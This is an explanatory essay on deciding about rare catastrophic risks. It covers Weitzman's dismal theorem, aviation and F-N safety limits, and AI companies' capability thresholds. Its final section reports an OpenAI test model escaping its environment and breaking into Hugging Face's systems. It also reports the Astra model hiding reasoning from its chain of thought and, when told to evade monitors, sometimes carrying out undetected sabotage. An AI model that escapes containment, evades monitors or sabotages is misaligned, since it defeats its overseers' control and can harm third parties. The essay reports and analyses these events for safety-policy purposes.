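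In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues that climate policy faces a severe version of this problem. He starts by assuming that future economic growth follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. Analysts have to estimate the width of the curve from a finite number of observations, so they can never rule out a very wide one. When they average over all the possible widths, the resulting distribution has fat tails, which are fatter when there are fewer observations.

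Weitzman then assumed that a loss hurts people more the less they have left. In his model, this effect grows faster than the probability of ruin shrinks, so the expected value of securing a little extra consumption for the future has no upper limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Capping the worst possible loss makes the answer finite but dependent on the cap. Weitzman set his cap by extending the value of a statistical life to civilisation as a whole. One plausible figure for that value implied that people could lose up to 99% of their consumption, a figure ten times as high implied 99.9%, and he had no good way to choose between them.

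His main critic, Nordhaus (2010), showed in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a fat tail produces the result only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus also rejected the assumption that losing everything is infinitely bad. It implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is too expensive. Another complaint was that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may make no difference to which policy is best.

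Nordhaus proposed checking whether a decision stops changing as rarer events are considered. For example, a planner could set building rules for the kind of earthquake expected once in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. The analysis still works if the rules eventually stop changing, even though rare earthquakes matter, but no best rule exists if they keep changing. An AI developer could run the same check by adding rarer and worse scenarios.

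Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for such tails in three leading models of climate economics. They ran each model 100,000 times and measured how quickly estimates of climate damage became rarer as they grew larger. In two models, large estimates became rare fast enough for the average to exist. In the third, the average did not exist when the analysis gave heavy weight to the distant future. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates and could not reject the theorem. They cite an earlier finding that the theorem fails once the model allows people to cut emissions.

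Nobody has comparable evidence about AI. Murray and colleagues simulated annual losses from cyberattacks and found that the range of plausible averages widened in almost every scenario as they assumed more capable AI. This wider range reflects uncertainty in the estimates they collected and could shrink as records accumulate. Until then, an expected loss for the most capable models may depend heavily on the largest loss the analyst includes.

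### When the estimate's own argument may be wrong

A very small probability can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The probability a decision-maker needs is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

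In one example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Adding this to the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound gives a total about 1,000 times the report's figure.

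The correction matters much more for B than for A. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument behind B's estimate is flawed, and that if it is, the true chance of the loss is 1 in 10:

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

B's expected loss rises from $100 million to about $1.1 billion, above the invented limit of $150 million. Even if the chance after a flaw were only 1 in 100, the expected loss would be about $199 million, still over the limit. For A, a 1% chance of a flaw that raised the probability to 50% would increase the overall probability only from 10% to 10.4%.

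Ord and colleagues gathered evidence that flaws are common enough to matter. One statistical estimate suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers were experts who understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

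Particle physics provides a case closer to a release decision. Before an American collider opened, a safety analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Other researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Correcting it still gave a tiny estimate.

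The same reasoning applies to even smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues supposed that the collider's safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious error and that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The chance of disaster given such an error would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that established this.

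Mistakes can push an estimate in either direction, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. Independent arguments are a better remedy. The collider's later safety case argued first that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would have to shed their electric charge quickly to be dangerous at the collider yet harmless when created by cosmic rays (fast particles from space), and known physics suggests that they could not. Finally, the survival of dense stars ruled out fast-growing black holes. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

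An analyst can also leave out a scenario, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Critics of an American study of nuclear reactor safety said they worried more about accidents nobody had thought of than about those it listed. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability, based partly on the fact that no such accident had happened yet. AI has a much shorter record. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that current analysis is limited mainly by its failure to fill in the list of possible large-scale harms. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their likelihood and cost.

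### Whether the fault lies in the multiplication

Most of these failures come from the inputs. Once the formula for flawed arguments raises B's probability, B's expected loss is about 11 times A's. B also has the larger expected loss if severity is measured on a disutility scale that rises faster than dollars. A defender of expected loss can fairly say that the method accounts for catastrophes whenever the analyst includes them in the inputs.

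Ord and colleagues add that people should treat a risk as at least as bad as its expected loss, whether they simply average outcomes or are averse to risk. An honestly estimated expected loss above the limit is therefore a good reason to stop, but one below it is a weaker reason to proceed, because the analyst may have left out rare, extreme outcomes or trusted a fragile argument. Publishing the curve beside the total would let outsiders check for both problems.

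### When tiny probabilities dominate

Counting every catastrophe creates the opposite problem, because very unlikely ones can dominate the expected loss. Suppose a critic claims that a model has a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity, and counts 10¹⁶ future people among the victims. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, twice that of a disaster certain to kill 5,000 people. If the developer makes the event 1,000 times less likely, the critic can restore the total by assuming 1,000 times as many future people.

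Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it in terms of gains. For any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, some value *V* is large enough that a chance *ε* of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain. In the paper's main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

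Most people find that absurd, but the ways of avoiding it have drawbacks. One is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. An analyst could then remove B's risk from the calculation by dividing its 1 in 10,000 chance among 1,000 separate attack routes, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. Another is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. The importance of a further loss may then depend on how much value the world already contains, and so on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant to a decision today.

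Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory has some drawback of this kind. Suppose someone with a guaranteed prize can repeatedly accept a 1% proportional cut in the chance of winning in return for a vastly larger prize. Each trade looks attractive, but after 1,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 23,000, and further trades make it as small as one likes. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who always accepts reckless, and someone who refuses at some point timid, because refusing gives up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to accept each trade as an improvement but deny that the last gamble is better than the original prize, which means that "better than" no longer carries over from one step to the next.

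How much this puzzle matters in practice for AI depends on the probabilities involved. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that a rule sensitive to small chances of disaster would prohibit almost everything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. B's 1 in 10,000 is also large by the standards of this debate. A hundred independent releases like it, in use for ten years, would have nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one trillion-dollar loss.

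The formula for flawed arguments makes fanaticism harder to avoid, because no safety case is certain enough to reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero. Ord and colleagues considered whether their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answered that without a plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A developer could likewise ask how a claimed catastrophe would happen and why withholding the model would not carry a similar risk. But a developer using this test would also dismiss some real dangers, because nobody has yet worked out how they would happen.

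## Putting severity first: lexical rules and limits that tighten with harm

A developer can keep an average from hiding rare catastrophes by judging those catastrophes first. Engineers have done this for decades with aircraft, chemical plants and cars, using several kinds of rule that are easy to confuse.

### Three ways to put the worst harms first

Let *W* be the worst class of harm, here any loss of $100 billion or more, and let P(*W*) be its probability in one year. Under a strict lexical ordering, the developer chooses the option with the lowest P(*W*) and considers benefits and smaller harms only to break a tie. The lexical rule introduced earlier is less strict because it compares the benefits of all options with P(*W*) at or below a tolerated level *ε*.

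An absolute ban excludes every option for which P(W) is above zero, and doesn't rank the options that remain.

A falling limit gives each size of harm a maximum probability, which shrinks as the harm grows. The developer may proceed if

P(loss ≥ x) ≤ limit(x) for every size of loss x

The simplest version has one step. Suppose it caps the yearly chance of a loss of $100 billion or more at 1 in 100,000 and sets no limit on the chance of smaller losses. If not releasing a model carries no risk of *W*, the three rules treat the three invented releases as follows.

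| Rule | A | B | C, with the claimed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lexical ordering | Ties with not releasing | Rejected | Rejected |
| Absolute ban | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Pass | Fail | Only just passes |

A passes the limit because it cannot cause a loss above $1 billion. B fails because its chance of such a loss, 1 in 10,000, is ten times the limit. C exactly meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 if its safeguards cut the risk 1,000-fold, but fails if they cut it only 900-fold. A 67-fold cut was enough for C to meet the expected-loss limit of $150 million.

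AI companies' public commitments don't clearly separate these rules. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for "intolerable" risks. The promise covers severe risks "unless adequately mitigated", so it is closer to a limit on residual risk than to a ban. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) don't draw explicit red lines in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but they advise companies to weigh the likelihood of intolerable outcomes against their severity and to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. C would fail with any such margin.

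### What a strict ordering or a total ban would forbid

Under a strict lexical ordering, even the smallest increase in P(W) outweighs any gain elsewhere. Suppose one version of a medical model has a 1.00 in a billion chance of causing *W*, and another has a 1.01 in a billion chance but would save a million more lives a year. The developer has to choose the first. Two estimates of P(W) will almost never be exactly equal, so in practice the number of lives saved would almost never affect the developer's choice.

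This ordering also violates the condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that no outcome is so bad that someone would refuse every gamble containing it. A defender can reject that condition, but then has to accept choices like the one between the medical models.

An absolute ban may leave no permissible options. Withholding a model can also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if the model would have found the software flaw that attackers later use to shut down a power grid. If every option has some chance of leading to *W*, the ban forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

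The usual reply to both objections is to tolerate probabilities up to a small threshold *ε*, as the milder lexical rule does. If *ε* is 1 in 100,000, both medical models pass and the developer chooses the one that saves more lives. But the developer then accepts some chance of *W* in return for benefits, and somebody has to justify the value of *ε*.

A ban is also much easier to obey if it applies to an action or a design rather than an outcome. An aircraft manufacturer can guarantee that none of its planes depends on a single hydraulic pump, but not that none will ever crash. Laws that prohibit particular kinds of AI rely on the same distinction.

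### Aviation's two conditions for catastrophic failures

American rules for large aircraft combine a falling limit with a ban on a type of design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that each catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and also that it "not result from a single failure". The wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives approximate probabilities for each class of severity:

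| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Passengers in distress, possibly injured | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability 100-fold. The limit stops tightening at two deaths, so losing an aircraft with 20 people on board falls in the same class as losing one with 500.

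Under the ban on single failures, designers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". Suppose an aircraft would crash if a certain valve failed, and the valve fails once in 10 billion flight-hours. That is a tenth of the rate the numerical limit allows, but the design is still unacceptable. Now suppose the aircraft has two valves, either of which is enough to keep it flying, and each fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, both valves would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and the design meets both conditions. If the manufacturer cannot show that the failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure.

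The FAA has this second condition partly because it distrusts very small calculated probabilities. It says a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Ord and colleagues had the same worry about safety reports whose arguments might be flawed.

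Other parts of the rule prevent a low probability of one failure from offsetting a higher probability of another. In an FAA example, an accident happens only if one part fails while another already has a hidden fault. The chance of both is 1 in a billion, but the design does not comply because the hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the limit for such faults is 1 in 1,000. The example assumes the fault can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so inspecting the part every 250 hours would bring the chance down to the limit.

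Even the ban has exceptions. Engineers can disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but they may not use probabilities to argue this. Separate rules cover burst engine rotors and propeller debris.

A similar ban for AI would reject release C if defeating one safeguard, such as the misuse filter, were enough to make the $1 trillion loss possible. The developer could not avoid the ban by arguing that this would rarely happen.

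### F-N lines and their slopes

Some regulators of chemical plants use a limit that falls smoothly as the number of deaths rises. An F-N curve shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. It is a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, with deaths as the measure of damage. The regulator draws a criterion line on the same chart, and the plant's curve should stay on or below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a university textbook, gives the general formula:

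F(n) ≤ C / nᵅ

*C* is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and *α* determines how quickly the limit tightens. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −*α*. If *C* is 1 in 1,000 per year, the limits are:

| Number killed | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
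| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a slope of −1, frequency times deaths is the same at every point on the line. The limit therefore allows a plant with only one possible accident the same number of expected deaths, whatever the size of the accident. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold. TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse.

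"Risk neutral" is a misleading name for a plant that could have accidents of many sizes. On the earlier curve with the very fat tail, probability dropped tenfold for each tenfold rise in damage. That curve has a slope of −1, and its expected loss is infinite. A slope of −2 also limits the average loss. A plant that exactly followed the right-hand column of the table would average about 1.6 deaths per 1,000 years.

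The Netherlands uses the line in that column as a reference for individual industrial sites. Authorities can accept a plant that exceeds it, but they have to justify accepting any plant, including one that doesn't.

The slope of −2 can look arbitrary, but a proposal by a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences leads to it. The committee wanted to limit the expected number of deaths across the whole country plus three standard deviations, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year. Suppose the national limit is 3. For large, rare accidents the expected number is small enough to ignore, so the standard deviation can be at most 1. If 1,000 independent sites each have a yearly probability *p* of an accident that kills *n* people, then

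standard deviation ≈ n × √(1,000p) ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.001 / n²

This is the Dutch line. The steeper slope follows from treating large swings in the yearly number of deaths as bad in themselves.

British regulators started from a single point, which was that accidents killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended that point into a line with a slope of −1. It also noted that research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, so it preferred to guide decisions by expected deaths.

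A sloping line changes the result for release C. If a line with a slope of −2 allows a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, it allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 billion and a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $1 trillion. Release A just passes and B fails. C also fails, because its chance of a $1 trillion loss is 100 times the limit. Under the single-step limit, that loss counted as no worse than one of $100 billion.

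### Evans and Verlander on inconsistent decisions

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that these lines can produce unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The result depends entirely on the point where a plant's curve is highest relative to the line. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, express this as a score:

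v = the largest value of F(n) / limit(n)

A plant is tolerable if *v* is at most 1. If the limit is 1/*n* per year, a plant that has one accident every ten years on average, always killing 10 people, has a *v* of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it is just tolerable. It averages one death a year. A second plant's curve runs 1% below the limit all the way from 1 death to 1,000. Its *v* is 0.99, which looks slightly safer, but it averages about 7.4 deaths a year.

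The inconsistency appears when an authority judges two plants together. In Evans and Høj's example, one plant kills 10 people once in ten years and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each has a *v* of 1. If the authority treats them as one system and adds their limits, the combined limit is 2/*n*. Accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, so *v* falls to 0.55. Neither plant is safer, but the operator could now raise both accident rates by about 80% before reaching the limit.

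Expected deaths don't have this problem, because the total for two plants is always the sum of their separate totals. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise expected disutility, which can still give extra weight to large accidents.

Their argument is strong against using an F-N line as a complete measure of risk. It is weaker against using one as a gate alongside a limit on expected deaths, because that limit would catch the plant that averages 7.4 deaths a year. A regulator can also set a national limit and divide it among the sites, as the Dutch committee's approach allows, and check the total when companies merge or split their operations.

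### Action Priority in the car industry

In 2019, the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the risk priority number with a method called Action Priority. It uses a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ranks.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two faults with the same risk priority number of 120. One could kill or seriously injure someone, with ranks of 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and gets a high action priority. The other is barely noticeable, with ranks of 2, 6 and 10, and gets a low one. A high priority requires the team to either improve the design or write down a strong justification for leaving it alone, while a low priority requires no action.

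The table gives severity the most weight, but it isn't a lexical rule. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a presentation by an AIAG director, describes engineers considering all three ranks "at the same time". In Barsalou's version of the table, a fault with the highest severity still gets a low priority if it is rare and easy enough to detect, while a fault of middling severity gets a high priority if it is very common and hard to detect. The invented brake failure from earlier (ranks 10, 2 and 3) and the heater that blows cold air (ranks 4, 5 and 4) both get a low priority.

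According to Quality Digest (2020), the previous method required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. In that respect, it came closer to putting severity first than its replacement does.

Barsalou compared how the two methods sort faults, using 10,000 random combinations of ranks. The table gave 3,199 of them a high priority, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, a commonly suggested cut-off. Every rank was equally common in this simulation, which is unlikely in a real factory, so the figures don't show how much work a manufacturer would save.

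### Jumps between nearly equal cases

Any cut-off separates cases that hardly differ. Under the single-step limit, a release with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss fails with an expected loss of $2 million, while one with a 10% chance of causing a $99 billion loss passes with an expected loss of $9.9 billion. The cut-off also gives a developer a reason to argue for the lower damage estimate.

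Adding limits for smaller losses, or using a sloping line, removes the jump in severity. The jump in probability remains, since a 1 in 99,000 chance would fail and a 1 in 101,000 chance would pass.

Regulators soften the boundary in practice. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the one-in-a-billion figure, and Dutch authorities can depart from their line. The margin of safety that Raman and colleagues recommend protects against optimistic estimates, but it only makes the cut-off stricter.

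Limits on expected loss also have a cut-off, so they produce jumps too, as rules that put severity first do. Jumps do the most damage under a rule with a single step, because the rule doesn't limit harms just below that step.

### Whether irreversible harm deserves its own limit

A common reason for treating some harms separately is that they are irreversible. A company that causes a $1 billion loss can compensate the victims, find the cause and correct its estimates, but nobody could do this after human extinction. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment likewise singles out threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Irreversibility can also count against releasing a model when the choice is close, because a developer that withholds a model for six months can still release it later but cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

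Irreversibility is different from size, however. A rich society might recover from a $1 trillion loss within a decade, while an event that costs far less, such as the theft of a model's weights, could be permanent. A company that relies on this argument should define *W* by what people could not undo, which a dollar figure captures poorly.

The argument also supports a separate limit better than it supports a strict lexical ordering. Under a strict lexical ordering, a one in a trillion change in the probability of extinction would override every other consideration. Minimising expected disutility can avoid this while still giving extinction an enormous weight, but it multiplies that weight by a probability that no record of past events can check. A separate limit on P(W) stops benefits from offsetting a high chance of catastrophe, though it relies on the same unchecked estimate. Aviation's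 ban on single failures relies much less on such estimates, because inspectors can look for single points of failure in a design without first agreeing on how often each part will fail.

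## Capability thresholds as gates

Most leading AI companies also base their rules on what a model can do, which they can inspect. Any model that crosses a capability threshold must then pass a second gate on its safeguards.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, but the new version does not appear to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from 17 November, still assesses models against version 2's two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

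OpenAI starts with a minimum severity. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, and OpenAI leaves smaller harms to its other safety policies. Anterola and colleagues estimated $67.9 billion a year in extra cybercrime, which would fall below this minimum even if OpenAI counted every attack as part of one harm.

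The company then chooses which abilities to track. An ability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the minimum severity.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021.
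- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

A capability must meet every criterion, so extreme severity cannot make up for being hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list for further research, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires access to classified information. It stopped tracking persuasion because the risks did not fit the criteria. Three categories remain, each with two thresholds.

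| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
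| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

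To determine whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests for which it sets "indicative" scores in advance. It checks the results with slower studies, such as laboratory trials and attempts by experts to misuse the model. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. Because better tools may appear later, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, considers all the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine the decision.

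If the model is over a threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards and report on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes this as an assessment of residual risk. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Senior leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

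### Where likelihood enters

Likelihood first appears in the "plausible" criterion, which requires only a possible path to the harm. It appears again in the thresholds, where OpenAI links the High level in biology to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks using known agents. Likelihood matters most in the safeguards review, because reviewers have to consider how likely severe harm still is with the safeguards in place.

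OpenAI attaches no number to any of these judgements. Two reviewers could agree that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm in a year and still disagree about whether its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and they could not use the framework to settle it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

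The lack of a number is understandable, because a precise limit could make a guess look like a measurement. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of people inside the company, so it matters who they are. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

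### Google DeepMind's alerts and Meta's scenarios

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Companies have since arranged their gates differently.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold ahead of each one. Its tests should trigger the alert before a model reaches the critical level, leaving time to prepare. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's commitment to have bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan once a model triggers an alert. A model slightly below the critical level can therefore get attention that it would not get under a single cut-off. The wording of the levels also refers to expected harm, which includes likelihood,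 but again gives no figure. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research.

Meta's framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, used outcome-based thresholds in its February 2025 version. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a whole catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model would give significant help but not enough to complete the scenario, Meta would not release it.

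This approach accounts for obstacles an attacker faces that a test of one skill can miss, such as laboratory work. The drawback is that Meta's assessors had to judge the whole attack, including steps that no test of the model can measure.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used an if-then policy until February 2026, when it moved to an overall judgement of risk. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. For advanced AI research abilities, it also promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

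The policy's best-known test came with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had run a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It reported that those using the model with its safeguards removed scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. On this measure, the model was below the threshold of 2.8 times.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, as it had done for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that the model did need them. The safeguards included filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

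The measured result was about 10% below the threshold, a gap that chance can easily produce in a trial with human participants. A company's response to such a gap depends on whether it must show that the model is over the threshold before adding safeguards, or show that the model is under it before going without them. Suppose a threshold is 100 points, a model scores 95, and the test has a margin of error of 10 points. The true score could be anywhere from 85 to 105, so the company could show neither. It would therefore add safeguards only if it followed the second rule.

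The second approach is safer but more expensive, because it will catch some harmless models. It also makes the threshold less informative to outsiders. Anyone who knew only the 2.8 figure would have predicted the wrong decision for Claude Opus 4.

### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI faced a similar question the following year, at a higher level of danger. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, High for cybersecurity. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased successor. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

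OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. The company said its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

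A second reason for caution came in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI cited both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

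At the same time, OpenAI announced the revision of its framework, most of which dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported. The company restarted the large training run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

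In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical abilities.

### Whether OpenAI should have halted development

For Critical models, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it confirmed Astra's rating, it had announced an update but apparently had not published it.

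OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In mid-August, some of the model's training and testing met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. On a strict reading, this broke the rule. OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements, which suggests they were unfinished, and it had not published a general standard for Critical models.

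A looser reading of the framework favours OpenAI. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the standard, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, by which time it considered its safeguards adequate. This reading is defensible, but it leaves the instruction to halt with little force, because the company that wants to continue development also writes the standard and can finish it while development goes on.

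OpenAI gave several reasons for its confidence:

- In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried.
- The safeguards on OpenAI's released products at the time would have prevented the July breach, according to tests it ran afterwards.
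- Only a small group of testers would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, followed by more people working on defence.

It also argued that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that overall Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

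The main criticism of the framework predates Astra but applies more strongly to it. If the standard for High models was too vague to show how much assurance was enough, the public had even less information about the standard for Critical ones. Critics can point out that OpenAI published test results without stating in advance what results would have stopped the release. Defenders can reply that the company delayed work at considerable cost and disclosed findings that weakened its own case.

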